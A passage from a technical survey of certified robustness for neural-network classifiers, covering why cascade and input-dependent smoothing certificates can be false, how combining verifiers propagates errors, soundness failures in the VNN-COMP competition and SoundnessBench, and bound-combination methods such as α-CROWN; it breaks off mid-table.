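At x, only the second network has a certificate, so the cascade outputs y. That certificate correctly guarantees that the second network outputs y throughout the ball around x, including at x′. But at x′ the first network has a certificate for y′, so the cascade outputs y′ without reaching the second network. The first network's certificate is also correct, since that network outputs y′ at x too. The cascade's certificate at x is false because the cascade's output changes from y to y′ within the ball.

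A cascade of two linear networks with one input can certify every input at radius 1 even though its answer changes at some point on the line. Let the margin of class A over class B be −x in the first network and 3 − x in the second, with ε = 1. Even IBP is exact here. It certifies the first network for A below −1 and for B above 1, and the second for A below 2 and for B above 4. The cascade therefore answers A up to x = 1, using the second network between −1 and 1, and B above x = 1. The inputs 0.8 and 1.2 get certificates for opposite classes, although each lies within the other's certified radius. If we swap the two networks, the answer changes at x = 2 instead, and the cascade still certifies every input.

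The original results show something similar. For the cascades of small networks, Wong and colleagues report a robust error equal to the ordinary error. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, for example, both are 39.35%, so every picture that cascade classified correctly came with a certificate.

Even if the first network certifies its answer for an input, the cascade may not give the same answer for nearby inputs. After a small change to the input, the first network may give the same answer but no longer be able to certify it. The cascade then moves on to a later network, which may answer differently.

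### How often the certificates were false

Mangal and colleagues tested 15 cascades that Wong and colleagues had trained and published, each with two to seven networks of the same architecture. For each test picture that a cascade classified correctly and reported as certified, they searched for an allowed change to the picture that altered the cascade's answer. The table shows six of the cascades. "Refuted" is the share of these pictures for which they found such a change.

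| Cascade | Best single network, certified accuracy | Cascade, claimed certified accuracy | Refuted | Cascade, accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞, 0.1 | 95.54% | 96.33% | 88.71% | 11.17% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞, 0.3 | 56.21% | 65.41% | 88.87% | 7.67% |
| MNIST, ℓ2, 1.58 | 43.96% | 74.50% | 51.95% | 35.81% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 2/255 | 52.65% | 64.87% | 10.47% | 58.15% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 16.04% | 20.83% | 17.67% | 17.15% |
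| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 36/255 | 50.26% | 58.72% | 2.70% | 57.17% |

The first two rows contain the paper's headline results. The attack found adversarial inputs for up to 88% of the pictures claimed as certified and correct, and it reduced accuracy to 11%, compared with the cascade's claimed 97% (96.33% in the detailed results). The certificates it did not refute may also be false, since a slower version of the attack lowered the accuracy in the second row from 7.67% to 4.93%.

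Mangal and colleagues also say that a cascade's accuracy under attack is almost always below the certified accuracy of its best single network. Their figures support this for only seven of the 15 cascades, all on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy under attack is always higher than the best network's certified accuracy, so those cascades may be more robust than their best member, though nobody has proved it. The cascade behind the 36.41% figure was not among the 15, because the published version contained only one network. Since its certificates rest on the same invalid rule, 36.41% is not a proven upper limit on its error.

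### Voting

A cascade fails because its answer depends on which networks have certificates, and that can change between nearby inputs. One sound alternative is to average the networks' scores and verify the result as one large network. Mangal and colleagues propose a weighted vote, which needs only each network's answer and certificate.

Each network has a fixed weight, and the weights add up to 1. The label with the largest total weight wins, whether or not the networks behind it have certificates. Let V(y) be the weight of the networks certified for the winning label y, V(j) the weight of those certified for a rival j, and U the weight of all networks without a certificate. The vote counts as certified if, for every rival j,

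V(y) > U + V(j)

The V(y) networks certified for y still vote for y everywhere in the ball. At worst, all U uncertified networks vote for the same rival j, which then has U + V(j) votes. If V(y) is larger than U + V(j) for every rival j, y still wins.

For the two linear networks with equal weights, V(A) = 0.5 and U = 0.5 at x = 0.8, so the rule correctly gives no certificate there. If we add a third network with margin 2 − x and give each network a weight of one third, the majority answer changes at x = 2. The rule then certifies A below 1 and B above 3, which are exactly the inputs more than 1 away from x = 2.

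The drawback of voting is that one certificate is no longer enough. With three equally weighted networks, at least two must have certificates for the same label. Mangal and colleagues give an example with 100 inputs, of which each network certifies 50. If exactly two networks certify each of the first 75 inputs, the vote certifies 75, which is the most possible because there are 150 certificates and each input needs two. The vote certifies only 25 if all three networks certify the same 25 inputs and each of the other 75 has a single certificate.

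Networks trained for a cascade certify too few of the same inputs for an equal vote to work, because each learns what the others could not certify. An equal vote among the networks of the first cascade in the table certified 0.01% of the MNIST test set, against 95.54% for the best single network. Mangal and colleagues then used a program to learn the weights, but it usually gave more than 99% of the weight to one network, so the vote did no better than that network alone. They also trained three networks independently on all the data, but these were too similar, and an equal vote certified slightly fewer images than the best of them in most settings. Voting did not beat the best single network in any of their experiments. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the independently trained networks certified 42.35% with learned weights, while the best one alone certified 46.43%, which contradicts the paper's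 statement that learned weights never do worse.

The vote can use more detailed certificates if the attacker needs separate changes to affect each network. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) deals with an attacker who changes labels in the training data. For each classifier in the ensemble, a certificate gives the number of label changes needed to alter its vote, and an optimisation finds the set of altered votes that changes the winner with the fewest label changes. These numbers can be added when the classifiers learn from separate parts of the data, but not when the attacker perturbs a picture, because a single change reaches every network at once.

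### Randomized smoothing certifies another classifier

The same question arises with only one trained network when the certificate comes from randomized smoothing. This method adds random Gaussian noise to the input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy, and answers with the most frequent class. Written as a formula, if f is the network and σ the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate, the smoothed classifier is

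g_σ(x) = the most probable value of f(x + noise)

Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *Robust and Accurate*, restate the guarantee that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved for it in 2019. If the winning class has probability at least p > ½, and all others together have at most 1 − p, then g_σ gives the same answer everywhere within the ℓ2 radius

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 · 2.33, or about 1.16. The formula comes from the worst possible network, one that separates the classes by a flat boundary. Moving the input a distance d towards that boundary lowers the winner's probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which reaches ½ exactly at d = R. In practice a program estimates p from samples, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

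The formula uses only the votes, not the weights, so the method works on networks far too large for bound propagation. But the certificate applies to g_σ, not to the network f, and f may classify the same input differently. Each value of σ also defines a different classifier.

Suppose f labels a number x "inside" if it lies between −1 and 1, and "outside" otherwise. At x = 0 with σ = 0.5, about 95.4% of the noisy copies fall inside, so g returns "inside" with a radius of about 0.85. With σ = 2, about 61.7% fall outside, so g returns "outside" with a radius of about 0.60. Both certificates are true, but they apply to different classifiers. A table that counts an input as certified if any noise level certifies it pools certificates for different classifiers, as a cascade does.

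### Choosing the noise for each input

Several noise levels are useful because each has a drawback. Small noise keeps the classifier accurate but cannot give large radii, because a limited number of samples never proves that p is very close to 1. Larger radii are possible with large noise, but the image becomes harder to classify. Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing*, therefore search at each input for the σ that gives the largest radius.

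Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, show why the resulting radius is not valid, using an example that also works in one dimension. For the same f and the input x = 50, with σ = 20, about 99.8% of the noisy copies fall outside, and the radius is about 58. This ball contains x = 0, where the answer with σ = 20 is also "outside". But the method chooses σ again at x = 0. If its search starts at 0.25, it finds that less noise gives a larger radius, and the answer becomes "inside". The certificate at 50 applies to a classifier that uses σ = 20 everywhere, but the classifier in use changes σ with the input. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) makes the same objection to input-dependent noise, that the clean and the perturbed input must be given noise from the same distribution.

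Small differences in noise can do a great deal of harm in high dimensions. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 coordinates, and Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 almost always has a length close to 27.7, give or take 0.35. If σ is 4.7% smaller, the length is close to 26.4. The two kinds of noise hardly overlap, so a network could answer differently on each. Súkeník and colleagues prove that p = 0.999 at one CIFAR-10 input gives no guarantee about any other input whose σ is less than 0.953 times as large. For ImageNet, whose images are much larger, the limit is 0.994. These limits are for the worst possible network. A real network may behave better, but the smoothing certificate does not distinguish between the two.

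### Repairs

Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge the problem and propose storing every input the classifier has seen, with its answer and certified ball. A new input inside an old ball gets that ball's answer, and balls with different answers shrink until they no longer overlap. In the example, if 50 arrives first, the later input 0 gets the answer "outside". If 0 arrives first, it gets "inside", and the ball around 50 shrinks to a radius of about 49. The classifier's answers thus depend on the order of its inputs. Súkeník and colleagues add that two phones with separate memories could give answers that contradict each other's certificates.

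They also argue that the memory makes the radius formula pointless. If a certificate only means that stored balls don't collide, one could give each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures a radius of 4 or 5 and probably see no collision. Alfarra and colleagues report that none of their certified balls with different answers overlapped. By this argument, the lack of overlap shows how far apart the test pictures are and is no evidence for the radii.

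Súkeník and colleagues propose fixing this by letting σ vary so slowly that they can allow for the worst case at every distance. In their experiments, σ changes by at most 1% or 2% per unit of distance. The method improved on constant noise at σ = 0.12 and 0.25 but generally not at 0.5, and numerical problems kept them from using it on ImageNet.

A sound cascade is also possible. *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Jeong and Shin, 2023) starts with the largest noise level and accepts its answer if one class has a probability above a threshold, such as ½. Otherwise it moves to the next smaller level. Its certificate requires that no earlier stage become confident in a different class anywhere in the ball, the condition missing from the cascade of Wong and colleagues. Suppose that at noise level σ = 1 the most probable class is "cat" with 0.4, so this stage abstains. At σ = 0.25, "dog"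 has 0.99, which alone would allow a radius of 0.58. But an input change of length Φ⁻¹(0.6), about 0.25, could raise "cat" to ½ at the first stage, so the certified radius is only 0.25.

The remaining approach is to certify the choice of classifier. Horváth and colleagues use a selector that sends each input either to a smoothed classifier or to a more accurate network without certificates. An input counts as certified only if both the selector and the smoothed classifier are certified on it, and its certified radius is the smaller of their two radii. On ImageNet, the smoothed classifier alone had 57.2% accuracy and 42.2% certified accuracy at radius 1. One setting of the selector raised accuracy to 80.0% but lowered certified accuracy to 28.2%.

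For the two linear networks, this rule removes the false certificates. The cascade uses the second network from −1 to 1 and the first elsewhere, so it uses the same network throughout a ball of radius 1 only if the ball is centered below −2, above 2 or at exactly 0. The cascade is robust at all of these inputs. It is also robust between −2 and 0, but the rule gives no certificate there because the choice of network changes within the ball, even though the cascade's answer stays the same.

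Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) do the same for the noise level in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*. A first smoothed classifier selects σ from a short list, and its certificate guarantees that the selection stays the same within some radius. Inside that radius the second classifier has constant noise, so the usual formula gives a radius for it, and the final radius is again the smaller of the two. They checked their proofs in Lean. Certifying an image took 22.6 seconds instead of 14.1.

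The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for three constant noise levels, for the cascade of Jeong and Shin, and for the method of Sun and colleagues. The cascade and Sun and colleagues' method can each use all three levels.

| ℓ2 radius | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | Jeong and Shin | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 57.02% | 49.46% | 32.17% | 39.15% | 45.27% |
| 0.75 | 35.30% | 38.20% | 25.16% | 28.46% | 34.15% |
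| 1.25 | 0% | 19.54% | 14.49% | 15.95% | 17.84% |
| 1.75 | 0% | 0% | 7.32% | 7.91% | 8.83% |
| 2.5 | 0% | 0% | 2.15% | 2.34% | 3.14% |

In the first three rows, constant noise of 0.5 certifies more pictures than either adaptive method, but it certifies none at 1.75. The adaptive methods are therefore most useful to someone who needs one classifier to give certificates at both small and large radii. Taking the best constant level in each row would give higher figures than the adaptive methods at the first three radii, but those figures would come from different classifiers.

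The theorem of Sun and colleagues also allows a different network for each noise level. They suggest extending it in future work to networks with deterministic verifiers, using a smoothed classifier to choose among them. Such a system could use networks trained for different purposes, as the original cascade was meant to. Its certificates would be small near any input where the choice changes, even if the chosen network is very robust there.

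## Combining verifiers when one of them can be wrong

A union of certified sets is safe only if every verifier used is sound, and real verifiers sometimes certify inputs that are not robust. Let F₁ and F₂ be the false certificates of two verifiers, meaning the inputs in their certified sets C₁ and C₂ that lie outside the robust set R. The false certificates in C₁ ∪ C₂ are then exactly F₁ ∪ F₂. The second verifier cannot remove the first one's mistakes, because an input certified by the first stays in the union even if the second does not certify it.

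False certificates also concentrate among the inputs that only one verifier certifies, where they are hardest to notice. Suppose two verifiers certify 60 and 55 of 100 pictures, and 70 together. The first is sound, so it never certifies a picture that is not robust, but 3 of the second's 55 certificates are false. All 3 must then be among the 10 pictures that only the second certifies. The second verifier's error rate is about 5% overall but 30% among the certificates it adds to the union. Anyone who reports a union should therefore run stronger attacks on the inputs with a single certificate than on the rest.

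### Failure probabilities and agreement

Some verifiers use random samples and have a known probability of certifying a given input wrongly. If these probabilities are δ₁ and δ₂ for two verifiers of the same classifier, the probability that the union wrongly certifies the input is at most

δ₁ + δ₂

This limit holds whether or not the two errors are related. With δ₁ = δ₂ = 0.001, it is 0.002. It also applies when someone reruns one verifier with fresh samples until it succeeds, so 100 attempts at 0.001 each can raise the probability of an error to 10%.

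Errors accumulate over inputs too. With δ = 0.001 and 10,000 test inputs, the expected number of false certificates can reach 10. To keep the probability of even one false certificate below 0.001, each input needs δ = 0.0000001. This stricter δ reduces the radius certified by randomized smoothing only slightly. If all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same class, the radius falls from about 3.81σ to 3.60σ.

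The alternative is to count an input only if both verifiers certify it. If their errors are independent, the probability of a false certificate falls to δ₁δ₂, or one in a million in the example. But if half of each verifier's errors come from a component that both use, the probability is at least 0.0005, about 500 times as high. In the worst case, one verifier errs only where the other does, and requiring both to certify an input is no more reliable than using the better verifier alone.

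Verifiers often share components. SuperSimple, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT all compute bounds with the auto_LiRPA package, and several tools rely on the commercial solver Gurobi. For a programming error, fresh samples cannot reduce δ, because the program usually repeats the mistake each time it runs on the same input.

### Rounding, deployment and sampling

Rounding can make a certificate false in two ways. First, the verifier's own bounds contain rounding errors, so it may compute a lower bound of 0.0000001 when the true minimum is slightly below 0. A verifier can prevent this by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Second, the deployed network also rounds, and its output can depend on the order in which the computer adds numbers, which rounding the verifier's bounds does not account for.

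Suppose a margin is the sum of 100,000,000, 1, −100,000,000 and −0.5. The exact value is 0.5. In the usual 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers near 100,000,000 are 8 apart, so a computer adding from left to right loses the 1 and gets −0.5. If it adds the two large numbers first, it gets 0.5. Trained networks rarely contain such extreme terms, but someone could deliberately build a network that does. In ordinary networks, rounding is mainly a risk for certificates whose bounds are barely positive, and requiring a bound above, say, 0.0001 would remove most of that risk.

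Agreement between verifiers gives no protection if the network in use differs from the one they analysed. For example, engineers may store the weights as 8-bit integers to save memory, or a compiler may merge several layers. A guarantee from any verifier that read the original file then doesn't cover the network in use.

Probabilistic methods differ in what their probability means. For smoothing, it is the probability that the certificate is false. The tool NNV also includes a method based on conformal prediction, which runs the network on sampled inputs and computes a range that should, with a chosen probability, contain the output for another random sample. Such a range may hold for 99.9% of the allowed perturbations and still miss an adversarial example, because an adversary does not choose at random. This probability therefore cannot be used as δ in the formula above.

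NNV's results in the 2025 competition may be an example. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) lists results on 200 instances with CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. NNV claimed proofs for 190 of them and α,β-CROWN submitted counterexamples for 29, so at least 19 instances received both answers. NNV's claims may have come from the conformal method, which its developers added to handle larger networks.

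### Planted counterexamples

Most benchmarks cannot expose a false proof unless some tool finds a counterexample. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) solved this in *SoundnessBench* by training networks to have counterexamples known in advance. The benchmark has 26 small networks, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. Each input is a list of 10 to 75 random numbers with one of two random labels.

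For each network, they picked ten inputs and planted a counterexample near each. To make a counterexample, they moved every coordinate of the input up or down at random by 98% to 100% of ε, which puts it close to a corner of the cube. They also included ten inputs without a planted counterexample, so that developers could not assume that every instance was violated.

The network had to misclassify the planted points but classify everything around them correctly, so that attacks would not find them, and these two aims conflict. Zhou and colleagues trained it to misclassify the points by a margin of only about 0.01, because larger margins guide attacks towards them. They also trained on the perturbations that attacks had found over the last 300 rounds. In four test settings, training on only the newest perturbation left no hidden counterexamples.

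Finally, they ran strong attacks, including AutoAttack and PGD with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each, and discarded every planted instance on which an attack succeeded, leaving 206 of the 260 planted counterexamples. On one network with 25 inputs and ε = 0.5, the nearest correctly classified point was on average 0.00026 away from the planted one. A cube of that half-width fills about 10⁻⁸² of the allowed region, so random sampling provides little information about such networks.

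Zhou and colleagues then gave each of four verifiers 100 seconds per instance. Every planted instance is violated, so any proof is false. The table shows the false proofs. If a tool can split either neurons or the input region into cases, each option has its own row.

| Verifier | Type of network | False proofs |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting neurons | average pooling | 10 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | average pooling | 7 |
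| NeuralSAT, splitting neurons | average pooling | 10 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | average pooling | 4 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | tanh | 10 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | vision transformer | 19 |
| Marabou, 2024 version | – | 0 |
| PyRAT | – | 0 |

The errors in the first four rows have a single cause. An average pooling layer slides a window over an image and outputs the mean of the pixels inside it. auto_LiRPA assumed that the window always moves by its own width. In these networks it did not, so the tools in effect analysed a different network, and auto_LiRPA returned wrong bounds without a warning. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT produced the same ten false proofs when they split neurons, so requiring both to certify an input would have removed none of them. The developers of auto_LiRPA have since fixed the error. The cause of Marabou's false proofs is unknown, though its developers suspect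 its interaction with Gurobi.

Requiring agreement with PyRAT would have removed all ten false proofs. It would also have left no certificates on the average pooling networks, because PyRAT certified no inputs there, with or without planted counterexamples.

A verifier that passes this test may still be unsound. Zhou and colleagues deliberately broke α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT and measured how serious an error had to be before the benchmark exposed it. In one experiment, the tools discarded a random share of the cases they were supposed to check. On the four networks tested, false proofs appeared only when that share was at least 38%.

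### Rules for wrong answers

VNN-COMP gives 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, nothing for a timeout, and −150 for an incorrect result. One caught error cancels fifteen correct answers. If a tool's answer is wrong with probability q and every error is caught, answering pays off on average when

10(1 − q) − 150q > 0

that is, when q is below 1/16. If only half of the errors are caught, the limit rises to 1/8. The results also show that a negative total on a benchmark counts as a score of zero, so once a tool has lost a benchmark, further errors on it cost nothing.

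The organisers usually do not know the right answer. When tools disagree, the tool that reports a violation must supply a counterexample that the organisers can run. If the counterexample is valid, every tool that claimed a proof is wrong. If nobody supplies one, the proof counts as correct. This rule is reasonable because a counterexample is much easier to check than a proof, but it rewards false proofs on instances where no attack can find a counterexample.

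That happened in 2023 on the vision transformer benchmark. Its creators had removed almost all instances with known adversarial examples, and no participant found another. Marabou reported proofs for every instance, but Zhou and colleagues note that these later proved unsound because of a problem with an external solver. ACT's 200 proofs on the same benchmark in 2026 may be correct, but the absence of a penalty is almost no evidence that they are. On another benchmark that year, with eight violated instances, ACT found one valid counterexample and received seven penalties.

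SobolBox, whose developer calls its proofs unsound, also benefits from this rule. On a 2026 benchmark of image generators, it received points for nine proofs, one more than any other tool, and two penalties. Combining its results with α,β-CROWN's eight proofs would add at least one certificate that rests only on sampling.

### Thirty proofs on violated instances

The 2025 competition included a 50-instance version of SoundnessBench. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the property is violated in all 50 instances, yet in their main results they credit two tools with a total of 30 proofs and give them no penalties. They also scored every tool a second time, accepting counterexamples that miss a violation by up to 0.000001.

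| Tool | Counterexamples | Claimed proofs | Points, zero tolerance | Points, small tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 50 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| NeuralSAT | 30 | 12 | 420 | −1,500 |
| CORA | 0 | 18 | 180 | −2,700 |

The list of individual results is misleading here. All 50 of α,β-CROWN's answers were counterexamples, as were most of NeuralSAT's, but the list labels all 50 instances "UNSAT", the term for a proved property. Because it also shows a running time for α,β-CROWN in every row, two or three tools seem to have often proved the same instance. The label is also wrong on TinyImageNet, where the rows with CORA's running times are marked "UNSAT" although CORA submitted five counterexamples and no proofs.

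The organisers did not penalise the 30 proofs under zero tolerance because they judged them by the submitted counterexamples, not by the known answers. α,β-CROWN's counterexamples earned points under that scoring but apparently did not count as refutations. They did count once a small tolerance was allowed, and all 30 proofs became errors. Rounding is the likely reason. Kaulen and colleagues introduced the scoring with a small tolerance after finding that the same counterexample can give different outputs on different hardware, so that it no longer violates the property when the organisers run it.

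The proofs are probably false all the same. If the 2025 networks were trained like those in the original paper, they misclassify the planted points by about 0.01, far more than rounding can explain. (The team behind α,β-CROWN created this benchmark, and its tool was the only one to find a counterexample for every instance.)

Judging by their running times, NeuralSAT and CORA don't appear to have shared a bug. Thirty of NeuralSAT's 42 answers took between 9 and 17 seconds and twelve took about 84, which matches its 30 counterexamples and 12 proofs. If the slow answers are the proofs, CORA claimed proofs for at least three of the same instances. With 12 proofs from NeuralSAT and 18 from CORA on 50 instances, unrelated errors would coincide on about four (12 · 18/50 = 4.3). Requiring the two tools to agree would have reduced the false proofs from as many as 27 in the union to about three. With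 the average pooling error, the same requirement would have removed none. Requiring agreement therefore helps much more when the tools share little code, though 50 instances are too few to estimate how much more.

### The 2026 rules and penalties

The small tolerance changed more than these 30 verdicts. Across the whole regular track in 2025, 433 claimed proofs counted as correct under zero tolerance but incorrect under the small one. Of these, 382 came from SobolBox, 19 from NNV, 18 from CORA, 12 from NeuralSAT and 2 from PyRAT.

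A tolerance can also make a correct proof look wrong. Suppose the smallest margin is 0.0000005. The margin is positive, so the property holds and a proof of it is correct. But a checker that allows an error of 0.000001 also accepts the input with this margin as a counterexample. Both results are correct because the proof and the checker address slightly different problems.

Under the 2026 rules, such a borderline counterexample still earns full points but can no longer refute a proof. A false proof therefore receives no penalty if the only known counterexamples are borderline, so a user who merges competition results should look for instances with both a reported proof and a reported counterexample.

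Ladner and colleagues report the following errors under these rules. safeNLP is a benchmark of 1,080 sentence classification problems.

| Tool | Incorrect results | Of these, on safeNLP | Accepted proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 661 | 254 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 | 1,639 |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 | 683 |
| SuperSimple | 14 | 0 | 544 |
| ACT | 10 | 0 | 799 |
| SobolBox | 2 | 0 | 204 |
| CORA | 1 | 0 | 878 |
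| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 0 | 1,982 |

The other five tools had none. Developers created one of them, Vibecheck, in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

These counts are a poor measure of unsound proofs because they also include missing and invalid counterexamples. Agate's developer explains that a last-minute bug corrupted the counterexamples the tool wrote out, and none of them was accepted. Such a bug lowers Agate's score but adds no false certificates to a union, so its 254 proofs may all be sound. For the other tools, the totals do not separate unsound proofs from counterexample errors.

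### Testing verifiers and checking proofs

Benchmarks with known answers are the simplest remedy. Besides SoundnessBench, the competition uses SAT ReLU, which turns 100 random logic formulas, half of them satisfiable, into small networks. One part of each network evaluates the formula and another rejects inputs other than 0 and 1, so the property is violated exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The benchmark tests for both false proofs and missed ones. But CORA and NeuralSAT answered all 100 instances correctly in 2025, the same year they produced their 30 proofs on SoundnessBench. The organisers say they will explore scoring such benchmarks by the known answers.

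Developers can also test intermediate results. ACT runs the network on sampled inputs and compares the value of each neuron with the bounds computed for it. Any value outside its bounds reveals an error, even if the final verdict is right, but the test can miss errors that the sampled inputs don't expose.

A proof of the verifier's rules covers all inputs at once. For an unstable neuron with l < 0 < u, CROWN uses the rule that ReLU(z) is at most u(z − l)/(u − l). For negative z, the right-hand side is at least 0, as required. For positive z, it exceeds z by

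−l(u − z)/(u − l)

which is never negative, because l is negative and z is at most u. An automated solver can check such a rule by searching for numbers l, u and z that break it. If a programmer forgot the condition l < 0, the solver could return l = 1, u = 2 and z = 1, where the rule gives an upper bound of 0 although the neuron outputs 1. Once every rule is proved, the bounds are correct for any network built from these layers. However, the proof concerns the rules as written down. The program may implement them wrongly, and its arithmetic still rounds.

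The strongest remedy is to have the verifier write out a proof that a separate, much simpler program can check. The one-variable network shows what this can look like. At x₀ = 0.5 and ε = 1, let a and b be the outputs of neurons A and B, so that the margin is a − b + 0.4. The triangle relaxation provides three inequalities:

a ≥ 0

a ≥ x

b ≤ 0.25x + 0.125

The linear programming solver needs to report only three weights, 0.75, 0.25 and 1. The checker multiplies the inequalities by these weights and adds them up. The first two give a ≥ 0.25x, and subtracting the upper limit on b cancels x:

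a − b + 0.4 ≥ 0.25x − 0.25x − 0.125 + 0.4 = 0.275

The checker must also confirm that the three inequalities follow from the network, but it doesn't depend on how the solver found the weights. It can use exact fractions, so the solver's rounding errors don't affect the correctness of its check. If the verifier splits the problem into cases, it supplies such a list for each case, and the checker also confirms that the cases cover everything, which would expose a verifier that silently drops a third of the cases.

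When every certificate needs a checked proof, a false one can enter the union only if the checker accepts it, no matter how many verifiers are used or how unreliable they are. Even SobolBox could contribute if it could produce a valid proof. The checker still has to read the right network and specification, and proofs in exact arithmetic don't account for rounding in the deployed network.

Few users can rely on verifier proofs yet. Zhou and colleagues point out that existing methods for producing them are specific to particular verifiers, and Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition.

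## Combining bounds before the verdict

A union of certified sets uses only the verifiers' final answers. The bounds behind those answers contain more information, and two verifiers that both fail on an input may still have computed enough between them to prove it robust. Suppose an input has two rival classes and two verifiers find these lower bounds on its margins:

| | First rival | Second rival | Certified |
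|---|---|---|---|
| First verifier | 0.3 | −0.1 | no |
| Second verifier | −0.2 | 0.4 | no |
| Larger bound for each rival | 0.3 | 0.4 | yes |

Both the union and a portfolio leave this input out. But the first verifier has proved that the first rival can never win, and the second has proved the same for the second rival, so together their bounds certify the input. Neither verifier's bound exceeds the true minimum margin M_j, so the larger one doesn't either. Every input in the union also stays certified, because the larger bound is never below either verifier's own.

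Combining bounds takes almost no computation beyond running the verifiers, but each verifier must save a bound, or at least a verdict, for every rival class, which means nine per picture for CIFAR-10. If a verifier reports only one verdict, the user can pose each rival class as a separate problem. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) set up their test problems this way in *Fast and Complete*, checking for each picture whether one chosen rival class can win. A full certificate requires proof that none of the nine rival classes can win, and the proofs for different classes can come from different verifiers.

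A weighted average of two valid lower bounds is also a valid lower bound. With equal weights, the bounds in the table become 0.05 and 0.15, which still certify the input. The larger bound is never worse than the average for certification, but the average is useful in training. Zhang, Chen and colleagues train with a mixture of the IBP and CROWN-IBP bounds, starting with CROWN-IBP alone, because IBP's bounds are very loose at first, and gradually shifting all the weight to IBP. On their large CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255, the lowest verified error fell from 70.81% with IBP training to 66.94% with the mixture.

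### Optimising the slopes

When there is only one rival class, taking the larger bound may not help. On the one-variable network at x₀ = 0.5 and ε = 1, IBP and CROWN both give −0.1. But CROWN computes a linear function before it computes a number, and two such functions can prove more than their two minima. With lower slopes of 0 and 1 for neuron A, the functions are

slope 0: m(x) ≥ 0.275 − 0.25x

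slope 1: m(x) ≥ 0.275 + 0.75x

The first reaches its minimum of −0.1 at the right end of the ball, x = 1.5, and the second at the left end, x = −0.5. If we add three quarters of the first to one quarter of the second, x cancels and the bound is 0.275 everywhere. So two failed CROWN runs can certify the input together if we keep their linear functions. We would get the same result by giving A a lower slope of 0.25.

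Real networks can have thousands of unstable neurons, so nobody can try every combination of slopes. α-CROWN, which Xu and colleagues introduced, searches for good ones by gradient steps. If L(x, a) is CROWN's linear bound for a list of slopes a, the aim is to find

max over a, each slope between 0 and 1, of [ min over x in the ball of L(x, a) ]

A step has three parts. The program computes the bound with the current slopes, calculates how a small change in each slope would affect it, and moves the slopes in the direction that raises it. Any slope that leaves the range from 0 to 1 goes back to the nearest end. For the one-variable network at x₀ = 0.5, the bound is 0.4 − 0.5a for slopes of 0.25 or more, so lowering the slope by 0.1 raises the bound by 0.05. Starting from CROWN's adaptive slope with a step size of 0.5, the search goes as follows:

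| Step | Slope of A | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.1 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.025 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.275 |

The first step is already enough for a certificate, as is any slope between about 0.07 and 0.8. The search is sound even if it doesn't find the best slopes, because every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid lower line. A poor search only gives a looser bound. A program that starts from CROWN's slopes and keeps the best bound it finds also certifies every input that CROWN certifies.

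More steps take more time, since T steps need T full backward passes, as Le and colleagues point out. They also note that DeepPoly is the case T = 0. LeCates and Wu use 20 steps in Luna. On CIFAR-100 networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, Luna took an average of 13 seconds per instance to compute lower and upper bounds on a GPU, and auto_LiRPA took 25 seconds.

Like β-CROWN, α-CROWN can give tighter bounds than the triangle LP by also tuning the slopes used to compute the hidden ranges. Xu and colleagues explain that an LP cannot adjust its ranges because the problem would no longer be linear. In their example, α-CROWN's bounds soon became tighter than those from an LP built with the initial ranges. A new LP built with the improved ranges was slightly tighter still, so the two methods work well in sequence.

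α-CROWN still bounds each neuron separately, so the barrier for such relaxations remains. *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (2024) concludes that any tighter method must consider explicitly whether each ReLU is on or off. That goes too far, since relaxing several neurons jointly can also help, though it too can miss robust inputs unless the verifier splits cases.

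### Sharing ranges between methods

CROWN needs a range for every hidden neuron, and any method may supply it as long as the range contains every value that the neuron takes. Because CROWN-IBP takes these ranges from IBP, it needs only one backward pass, from the margins. For L layers of n neurons and k classes, Zhang, Chen and colleagues give the costs, up to constant factors, as

CROWN: Ln²(Ln + k)

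CROWN-IBP: Ln²k

With seven layers of 1,000 neurons and ten classes, CROWN-IBP takes about 700 times less computation by this estimate. It can fail to certify inputs that IBP certifies. But IBP's forward pass also produces margin bounds, so taking the larger of the two bounds for each rival class keeps every IBP certificate with almost no extra computation.

One can also run both methods at every neuron and keep the overlap of their ranges. The neuron's true values lie in both ranges, so they lie in the overlap. A network with two inputs, x and y, shows what this can gain. Its first layers compute the one-variable margin m for each input separately, and its final margin is

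ReLU(m(x)) + ReLU(m(y)) − 1.5

Around the input (4, 0.1) with ε = 1, the true minimum is 1.4 + 0.4 − 1.5 = 0.3. IBP is loose for x and CROWN is loose for y, as at the same two inputs of the one-variable network:

| Method | Lower bound on m(x) | Lower bound on m(y) | Final bound |
|---|---|---|---|
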